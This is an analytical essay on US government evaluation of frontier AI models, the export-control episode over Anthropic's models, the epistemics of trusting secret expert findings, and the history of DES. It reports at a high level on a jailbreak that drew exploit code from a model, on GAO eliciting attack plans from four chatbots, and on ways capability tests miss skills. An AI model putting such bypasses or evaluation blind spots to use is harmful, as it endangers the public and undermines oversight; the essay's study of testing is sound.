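The government already had a testing programme when Trump signed the order. CAISI had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies took part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

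The public saw only some of the results. The Congressional Research Service noted that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST announced the total number of evaluations but didn't list the unreleased models or what CAISI had found in them. But CAISI was free to publish technical reports, and it did so.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed people quoted by the Wall Street Journal in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally. The same people said the White House had also made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

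The Journal's sources disagreed about the motive. Some officials resented the order for giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others had wanted security to count for more in the evaluations, and the powerful hacking abilities of some models had given them a good argument. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role, and none of the people quoted pointed to a published CAISI report that had done harm.

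The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much as possible. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. His main example of the value of publication was CAISI's warning to American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

CAISI started publishing again in July, at least about Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the developer's market value on 17 July, so this version must have come out later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. Either officials had relaxed the instruction or they allowed an exception for foreign models.

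Both reports include American models only for comparison. The first gives scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three were already available to customers, though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to approved organisations. The second refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Neither report includes CAISI's assessment of an unreleased American model, the kind the order is about.

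By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, including those related to cyber, biological weapons and chemical weapons. That month Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale had tested roughly 30 models on it. So CAISSI still does technical work that reaches the public, but the NSA's classified benchmark now determines which models get special treatment for their hacking ability.

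### The restrictions on Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory permits, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. The directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, so it disabled both models for everyone.

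Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department's letter didn't explain the government's concerns in any detail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed only that the department had sent the letter.

Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from journalists and Anthropic. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that the government had acted on a warning from a "trusted partner", which turned out to be Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that was said to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker might exploit one.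 The company called the jailbreaks simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

Nobody seems to have disputed that the jailbreak worked. The disagreement was about its severity, which someone could have tested by making the same requests to other public models and comparing the answers. Removing Fable 5 protected very little if those models gave equally useful help, but the government had a much better case if only Fable 5 could do it. Amazon is also an interested party because it sells its own AI models, but that doesn't change whether the jailbreak worked.

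The restrictions affected the government's own experts. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. A few days later, the Commerce Department restored access for selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

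In return, Anthropic accepted several conditions. It added classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests, and warned that for some weeks they would also interrupt ordinary coding work. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that it also promised the government early access to models for evaluation and information about jailbreaks. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds much like issuing a permit. He did not say what the analysis consisted of or what result would have led to a refusal.

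The classified benchmark might not have prevented any of this. It measures what a model can do, and Anthropic had never hidden that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The government worried that Fable 5's safeguards didn't contain that ability. A testing system based on capability would have marked the underlying model as covered without showing whether the public version was safe to release.

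OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. In June the White House asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners because of what the model could do. OpenAI complied but said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

In December VandeHei reported in Axios that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei didn't name the models or say what was wrong with them. The claim may partly refer to the three cases that were already public, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, but it comes in a passage about scrutiny the public doesn't know of, which suggests there were other cases.

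It is also unclear what "rejected" means when the law doesn't require approval. An official probably asked and a company agreed. After June, companies had good reason to agree, because they had seen the government shut down a competitor's best models on a Friday evening with no detailed explanation. Campus Technology also points out that the government is a large customer and a source of research funding. If this is how rejections work, there may be no formal decision for a court or a congressional committee to examine, and outsiders would see only that a model was released late or not at all.

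### What a classified test can and cannot show

Some tests require classified knowledge. If a model answers a question about the design of a nuclear warhead, most people can't tell whether the answer is right, and the people who can tell are not allowed to say so publicly. This is why the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's Claude models since 2024.

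The developer learns little from these tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report it published with the model in May 2025, explained that the NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect nuclear secrets. Anthropic did not publish the results, so readers could tell that the tests had taken place and that Anthropic then released the model, but not whether the model had done badly, whether the company had fixed any problem, or how hard the testers had tried.

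The one public number from Anthropic's work with the NNSA is the accuracy of a classifier they built to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The figure is hard to interpret without the test set. Almost all real conversations on the subject are harmless, such as those from students and people curious about power stations. If one in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier is wrong 4% of the time on both kinds, it will flag about 40 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it catches.

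On the NSA's benchmark, a verdict that a model is covered is more reliable than a verdict that it is not. If the director finds that a model is covered, the testers have presumably watched it do something difficult, such as break into a protected network. A finding that a model is not covered means only that the testers did not see it do such a thing, yet it lets the developer skip the early-access stage.

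The joint report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how easily testing can miss a capability. British and American testers ran the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If a model's true success rate is one in ten, testers who make three attempts will see no success 73% of the time (0.9³), and testers who make ten will see none 35% of the time, while an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

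How a test is run also affects the score. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It switched off the American models' outer safeguards but did not remove their trained tendency to refuse some requests, so a refusal could still be mistaken for an inability. Failures on AISI's simulated networks are similarly hard to interpret, because a model may lack hacking skill or may just lose track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders, so a success doesn't show that the model could beat a well-run security team.

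Readers know about these problems because the testers published their methods. They can also notice things the testers didn't point out. The GLM-5.2 report gives that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks, while the Kimi K3 report gives GLM-5.2 24%. The difference is probably due to a change in the setup and doesn't affect the conclusions, but anyone can see it and ask about it. If a model's score were close to the NSA's threshold, a difference of that size could decide whether the model was covered.

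Time also limits testing. Rosen and O'Brien noted that outside evaluators working with AI companies had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. The order allows at most 30 days before a model's release, and the government may want to spend some of them using the model to find flaws in its own networks. Rosen and O'Brien also argued for testing biological, chemical and nuclear abilities, and for including models that a company keeps for internal use. If a company never plans to release its best model, the 30-day period before release never begins.

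### How much of a test needs to be secret?

Testers have good reasons to keep their questions secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could help an attacker choose or improve a model. Developers might also train their models on published questions, on purpose or by accident, and the scores would then overstate what the models can do. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this as a reason for not publishing the chemistry benchmark's questions.

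Testers can hide the questions and still publish the scores. CAISI has a private test called PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, an older model. Z.ai couldn't have prepared for the secret questions, and customers could use the score CAISI published to correct for Z.ai's optimism.

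AISI publishes more about American models than CAISI does. In July it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did better than Claude Mythos 5 on its simulated network attack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published a covert test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in November. Its staff posed as ordinary users and got information from all four that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, such as how to build a bomb or damage the electricity grid. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, experts GAO consulted confirmed that the plans would work. GAO withheld the prompts, the recipes and which model produced which plan.

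GAO could say quite a lot because its main result was simply that safeguards could be bypassed, which it managed with every model it tried. The NSA has a harder problem, because announcing that a named, unreleased model has crossed the threshold would tell foreign spies which company to steal from. That risk justifies silence before a release, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the result once millions of people are using the model, and it doesn't explain why the unclassified framework is unavailable.

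### One agency or several?

The main argument for putting the NSA in charge is its skill. VandeHei wrote that no other federal agency has the technical ability and staff to attack the best models and see what they do. The NSA's hackers know which kinds of attack work against real targets, and they can compare a model's output with secret tools that civilian testers have never seen. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying in May that CAISI lacked the big companies' staff and computing power for rigorous testing. A single agency can also decide quickly and limit how many people handle secret information.

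Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. This overstates the director's power if the Treasury and CISA really share control of the threshold. Still, an agency that helped design a test is badly placed to notice what the test leaves out, and the Treasury and CISA have much less experience of offensive hacking.

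Liu's argument doesn't depend on it, but the NSA also has an interest in using these models itself. Kosiba's remarks about access were partly about acquiring better technology for the agency, and in a memorandum of 5 June the president told the security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff. A model that is very good at breaking into networks is dangerous to the public but useful to the NSA, so the agency might be tempted to keep it from others for longer than safety requires, or to treat 30 days of testing as 30 days of exclusive use. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but outsiders would be unlikely to know because the results are secret.

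Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience of AI and cyber work. Their contracts limit what they can do for others, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would assess the evidence and the agencies would make the final decision, much as happens when the government approves cloud computing services. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

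The centres would be more independent of the AI companies than of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which already pays for much of the assessors' work and would choose them under Liu's plan. An assessor who embarrassed the agency might worry about the next contract. Even so, a second team could notice that the testers had made too few attempts or used a poor prompt, errors common enough in ordinary evaluations to be worth looking for. The team would add much more if it designed some tests of its own, because rerunning only the NSA's benchmark would miss whatever the benchmark missed the first time.

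Rosen and O'Brien would let qualified evaluators from outside government test the models too. They worry mainly that government staff may not keep up with the number of new models. Like Liu, they think someone besides the agencies should look at the evidence. But Liu's assessors could enter a classified facility immediately, while many private evaluators would first have to wait for clearances.

Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get powerful models before anyone else. Early access is valuable for both defending a network and beating a competitor, but the order contains no such criteria. If they were published, a hospital group or a small bank could see whether it qualified and complain if a less suitable company got access first. They wouldn't need clearances to do this, because they wouldn't have to learn anything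 about the benchmark.

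## When is it rational to believe a specialist whose evidence is secret?

Outsiders who cannot read a secret test or proof can still learn something about the people who vouch for it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a listener whose eyes are closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. It is reasonable for the listener to believe the descriptions, but not after opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded.

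How much to trust a specialist about a secret finding depends partly on how much of the evidence the specialist has seen. Someone who has read the whole argument for an encryption flaw deserves more trust than someone who heard a half-hour summary, and outsiders can sometimes find out which the specialist did.

Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman replied that laypeople can often find reasons to trust one expert more than another. He discussed five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was considering open disputes, such as two expert witnesses contradicting each other in court.

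### What secrecy does to each kind of evidence

Most premises in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a layperson cannot judge whether they are true. But a layperson can watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because witnesses can rehearse them.

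Secrecy removes most of this evidence. Critics can't find errors in a proof they haven't read, and a specialist can't answer them fully without revealing the proof. When a criticism goes unanswered, outsiders can't tell whether the specialist has no answer or isn't allowed to give one.

*Appraisals* include degrees, jobs, prizes and the opinions of colleagues. Outsiders can still use them fairly well when the evidence is secret if they know who the specialists are, which they don't for the encryption weaknesses reported to the NSA. A security clearance shows that the government trusts someone with secrets, not that the person is good at mathematics, so it can't replace these appraisals. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that a candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. If a secret speciality consists of a few offices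 that train and promote one another's staff, their good opinion of each other is weaker evidence. A mathematician who published openly before joining such an office has credentials from people outside it.

*Interests and biases* are easier to see. People without a clearance can learn that Anthropic sells AI models and that the NSA wants to use them. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published research on new cancer drugs by who paid for it. Studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofits sponsored them and 5% of the time when drug companies did. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. A secret field may have no rivals with the access to point this out.

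Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has demonstrated expertise to people who know no astronomy. Similarly, a patient can notice that a doctor's treatments work, and a doctor choosing from tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to succeed repeatedly by guessing.

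The public can judge a specialist's track record only if it learns both the predictions and the outcomes, and a government may classify either. The government may also choose which old cases to release, and it has a reason to prefer its successes. But Goldman accepts that a proven expert can train others or vouch for them, so one public record can support trust in several people. A government could therefore gain some credibility by showing its evidence to a few cryptographers whom the public already has reason to trust.

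*Agreement* is the easiest kind of evidence to count. It is also easy to count wrongly, and probability theory shows by how much.

### What are one report and three reports worth?

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

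The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the report if the problem is serious, divided by the probability of hearing it if the problem is not serious.

Suppose a network official thinks there is a 10% chance that a newly reported weakness is serious. The odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9. A specialist who has seen the evidence says "serious" with probability 0.9 if the weakness is serious and 0.1 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If the specialist says "serious", the odds become 1/9 × 9 = 1, a probability of 50%.

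The figure is this low, even though the specialist is right nine times in ten, because most such weaknesses are not serious. Out of 100, 10 are serious, and the specialist warns about 9 of them. The specialist also mistakenly warns about 9 of the 90 that are not serious, so half of the 18 warnings are false alarms.

Now suppose that three specialists of this quality all say "serious", and that each reached that view independently. The official can multiply by 9 three times:

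- likelihood ratio: 9 × 9 × 9 = 729
- new odds: 1/9 × 729 = 81
- probability: 81 ÷ 82, or about 99%

Finally, suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the three reports share a single judgement, perhaps because one specialist studied the evidence and the others repeated the conclusion. If so, the three reports are as likely as one. If not, they are as likely as three independent ones. The official has to average the two cases:

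- probability of three "serious" reports if the weakness is serious: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.45 + 0.3645 = 0.8145
- probability of three "serious" reports if it is not: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505
- likelihood ratio: 0.8145 ÷ 0.0505 = 16.1
- new odds: 1/9 × 16.1 = 1.79
- probability: 1.79 ÷ 2.79, or about 64%

Even a small suspicion of sharing makes a large difference:

| Chance that the three reports share one judgement | Probability that the weakness is serious |
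|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 50% |

If three specialists each raise a false alarm one time in ten, they will all raise the same one only one time in a thousand if they judge independently, but one time in ten if they rely on a single shared judgement. Almost all the risk of a unanimous false alarm therefore comes from shared judgement.

Unanimity should also make the official more suspicious that the specialists share a judgement. In the 50% case, three matching reports should raise the official's estimate of that probability to about 71%. The probability that the weakness is serious would be lower after ten matching reports than after three, at about 58%. Ten independent specialists who were each right 90% of the time would all recognise a serious weakness only about 35% of the time, so the official should expect at least one to disagree and question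 why none did.

### When does agreement add nothing?

Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru gains nothing by hearing the followers. Even when a follower agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, the agreement has no value as evidence if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

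A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert had some chance of noticing the first one's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may work separately, as when two laboratories run different experiments. Or the second expert may start from the first one's reasoning, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. Britain's approval of the American finding about encryption adds much only if GCHQ's mathematicians worked in one of these ways.

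In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not always hold. One exception is that if a good mathematician chooses one of several colleagues to rely on, that choice is some evidence that the colleague is reliable. The worked example excludes such evidence because it takes the specialists' reliability as known. But an ally that relies on the NSA because no one else has the evidence has not chosen it over other specialists, so its reliance is not evidence of this kind.

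The idea that larger groups are more reliable goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who proved his jury theorem in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

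*Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, explains why a secret ballot isn't enough to make votes independent. Voters who never speak to each other may still have heard the same witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room, and any of these can lead them to make the same error. An agency that keeps its reviewers in separate offices stops them from copying one another, but if they all start with the same briefing, they can still all be wrong for the same reason.

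Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how much adding jurors helps when they all see the same evidence. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the jury less likely to misread the evidence, but the hair is still misleading. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is correct approaches the chance that an ideal observer would reach the truth from the same evidence. If the evidence has a 10% chance of misleading even an ideal observer, a thousand reviewers will still be right only about 90% of the time.

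This limit matters little for a complete proof of an attack on a cipher, because any gap is in the text and additional readers make it more likely that someone will find it. It matters much more for findings that something is absent. If testers gave an AI model a poor prompt and the records don't show that a better one would have worked, the reviewers may all reasonably conclude that the model lacks the skill being tested. New evidence would help them more than additional reviewers would.

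### How much can an interested adviser convey?

The specialists in the example sometimes make mistakes, but they report what they believe, which an adviser with a stake in the decision may not do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and who cares about what the decision-maker does with it. In the model, the adviser conveys only a rough range, and the advice is more informative when the two want similar things.

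Suppose a weakness is equally likely to have any severity from 0 to 100. An official wants to spend an amount that matches the severity, while the advising agency always wants 10 more. Each wants spending to be as close as possible to its own target. If the official believed the agency's exact figures, the agency would report 40 when the severity was 30. An official who expected this would subtract 10, the agency would then add more, and the figures would become useless.

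But an official can still believe the agency if it uses only two words, "minor" for severity below 30 and "serious" for anything above. An official who hears "minor" spends 15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "serious" spends 65. When the severity is exactly 30, the agency wants spending of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any other severity, the accurate word brings spending closer to what the agency wants, so it has no reason to lie. If the agency wanted only 5 more than the official, it could credibly use three categories. If it wanted 25 more, nothing it said would be informative.

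Secrecy may not be the only reason a phrase like "significant threat" is vague, since outsiders would have little reason to believe a more precise claim from an agency that wants them to upgrade their encryption quickly. But the NSA also reads foreign communications, and the governments it spies on can read its warnings and upgrade too. It would therefore probably lose some intelligence by raising a false alarm, which makes its warning more credible than one from a company selling new encryption equipment.

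Concern for reputation can have a similar effect. In the model in *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), experts who want to seem well informed can credibly convey which way their evidence points but not how strongly. Chung and Harbaugh found that even experts known to be unbiased tend to recommend what the decision-maker already favours, and that decision-makers discount the advice accordingly. A specialist briefing a minister who has already announced a policy may be in this position.

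An official using Bayes' rule can account for a specialist's bias by raising the probability of a false alarm. If the specialist in the earlier example would say "serious" 60% of the time when the weakness was not serious, the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. One report would then raise the official's confidence only from 10% to about 14%.

### When is silence evidence?

Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, it is sound to conclude that an agency's evidence is weak if the agency won't show it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with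 seven would have promised seven. A buyer should expect an unlabelled box to be empty, because a seller with even one apple would have said so. Sellers who understand this therefore disclose exactly how many apples they have.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. This holds only if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell that something is missing.

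Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A minister who receives a one-page briefing from an agency with a case to make could similarly assume that the evidence left out is no stronger than the weakest point on the page.

When disclosure is forbidden, an agency's silence about its evidence is no reason to think the evidence is strong or weak. If the law banned labels on boxes of apples, full boxes and empty ones would look the same, and a buyer could learn nothing about a box's contents from its missing label. Similarly, an agency with a devastating attack on a cipher and one with a doubtful attack may both have to keep the details secret.

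Most real cases lie between these extremes, because officials have some discretion. Suppose an outsider thinks the evidence for a finding is equally likely to be strong or weak. If officials find a way to publish strong evidence 40% of the time and never publish weak evidence, they stay silent in 60% of the strong cases and all of the weak ones. Their silence should lower the outsider's confidence that the evidence is strong from 50% to 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 38%.

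Officials' silence is most informative when it concerns things they could safely reveal. An agency can't publish an attack on widely used encryption, but it could usually say how many people reviewed the attack, whether they read the full argument or a summary, and whether anyone disagreed. These facts would be of little use to an attacker, and the agency would have a reason to share them if they were impressive. Officials also keep quiet out of habit, so their failure to share these facts is only modest evidence that the review was weak, though it is better evidence than their refusal to publish the attack. The same reasoning applies to the White House's refusal to release its testing framework, which is unclassified.

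### What do costly actions reveal?

An adviser can also support a claim by doing something expensive. Milgrom describes how the economist Michael Spence explained higher education partly as a signal, with talented workers buying more of it to show employers their ability. The signal works only if workers without the talent don't find it worthwhile to buy as much.

When a briefed company spends heavily to replace its encryption early, the strength of that evidence depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Suppose the official is 50% confident that the weakness is serious after hearing one specialist. If the company would speed up its work 80% of the time when the weakness was serious and 20% of the time when it was not, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the official's confidence should rise to 80%. But if the company had already planned the work, it might do it 90% of the time when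 the weakness was serious and 80% of the time when it was not. The ratio is then 1.125, and confidence should rise only to about 53%. Cloudflare and the AI companies had already planned to move to post-quantum encryption, so the evidence is how far they brought the date forward.

An expensive action shows that a company believes something, not that the belief is true. If its engineers simply trusted the NSA's account, the company would have spent the same money whether the NSA was right or wrong, which makes it one of Goldman's followers despite the expense.

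Grossman also considers products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Specialists who can't show their evidence could similarly accept a penalty if their finding was wrong. This would work only if someone could tell that the finding was wrong, which is easier for a claimed attack on a cipher than for a warning that leads everybody to upgrade before anything happens.

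### Where would the numbers come from?

A sceptic can fairly object that the official cannot know any of these numbers. No one has published how often NSA specialists raise false alarms. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a broader sceptical case about outsiders' ability to decide which expert to believe. The answer also depends heavily on the probability the official starts with. After hearing the same specialist say "serious", an official who started at 1% should be at about 8%, and one who started at 30% at about 79%. People can also pick numbers that lead to the conclusion they already wanted.

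Even a known track record might not help with a new kind of problem. *Jury Theorems* points out that people who are right about most questions can still be wrong more often than right about particular confusing ones. Adding reviewers then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 11 independent reviewers has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. A cryptographer who has spent 20 years accurately judging attacks devised by humans might be wrong more often than right about unfamiliar arguments from an AI model, and an outsider would have trouble noticing.

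These objections are good reasons not to report "64%" as if someone had measured it. Whether 64% would justify replacing equipment depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. But some conclusions don't depend on the exact figures. For example, knowing how often specialists raise false alarms is usually more useful than knowing how often they miss real problems. In the original example, a specialist who never missed a serious weakness would raise the official's confidence from 10% to 53%, barely more than the 50% reached before. One who still missed a tenth of them but gave a false alarm in only one of every hundred cases without a serious weakness would raise it to 91%.

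The official can also compare two ways of strengthening a finding without knowing how reliable the specialists are, as long as their word is at least some evidence. The agency could ask ten more people whether they agree after hearing the same presentation, or it could give the raw material to one competent person who has not heard its conclusion. If the ten simply accept what they hear, the official's confidence in the finding should stay at 50%. If the one person independently reaches the same view, and is as reliable as the first specialist, it should rise to 90%.

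## Were earlier secret reviews of encryption right?

In three well-known cases, the US government vouched for encryption while hiding part of its design or the reasons for it, and outsiders later learned enough to judge whether the government was right. The NSA was involved in all three.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, wanted a single cipher for the government's unclassified data. It chose a design from IBM, asked the NSA to help evaluate it, and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

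The bureau published every step of the DES cipher, but IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the eight tables, called S-boxes, that were central to the design. Some outsiders suspected that the NSA had altered the tables so that it alone could break DES, and that it had made IBM shorten the key. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys for an attacker to try.

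Senate staff investigated both suspicions in a classified study, interviewing people at the NSA, IBM and elsewhere. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gave the public the conclusions in a few pages. According to the summary, the NSA had not tampered with the design, but it had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The NSA had also certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the cipher had no statistical or mathematical weaknesses. The committee said it could not settle the scientific argument about the key, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists its staff consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

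At a workshop in 1977, participants complained that they could not fully assess DES without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had found something sensitive in its tests and had asked the company not to discuss it publicly. Outsiders could not tell whether IBM was hiding a strength or a weakness.

The secret was an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference through the cipher. DES mixes key bits into the message before looking up the result in a table. It mixes the same key bits into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. The attacker therefore knows what difference enters the table without knowing the key. If the table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can guess how the difference will travel through the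 cipher's 16 rounds. The attacker can then work out parts of the key from pairs of messages that behave as predicted.

Academics worked this out for themselves in the late 1980s. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on another cipher, and the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon applied it to DES. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then wrote that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the criteria secret because the method works against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries.

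Coppersmith had a stake in the matter because he had helped design the tables, which he acknowledged. But readers could check his account, because the tables were public and the paper listed the rules the tables were supposed to follow. One rule is that among the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, at most 8 may produce the same output difference. Readers could also see how well the rules worked. The attacker's best route passes through three tables in every second round, and produces the difference the attacker needs with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. In Biham and Shamir's attack, this has to happen six times in a row. The attacker therefore needs about 234⁶, or 160 trillion, messages encrypted by the target with its secret key, which amount to over a million gigabytes.

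The NSA's certificate was still not quite complete. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith described a rule that would have protected better against this attack but, as far as he could remember, had not been among the criteria. He considered the attack much harder in practice than trying every key. Because the certificate was a finding of absence, the qualification "to the best of their knowledge" was important.

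The argument about the key went differently, because anyone who knew its length and the price of chips could join in. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine to try every key would cost $10–12 million and would need between six months and ten years to finish. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine could have tried every key in about nine days.

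By then the five to ten years in the Senate summary had long passed, so the scientists' estimate may well have been right. But the government kept renewing its approval of DES, and banks and businesses kept using it. According to an internal NSA history, later partly declassified, the agency had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The 1998 machine could have tried every 48-bit key in under an hour.

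The critics were right that the key would become too short, which they could work out for themselves. They were wrong about the tables. Secrecy kept them from assessing the design, so they had to guess, and the NSA's behaviour over the key gave them some reason to guess as they did.
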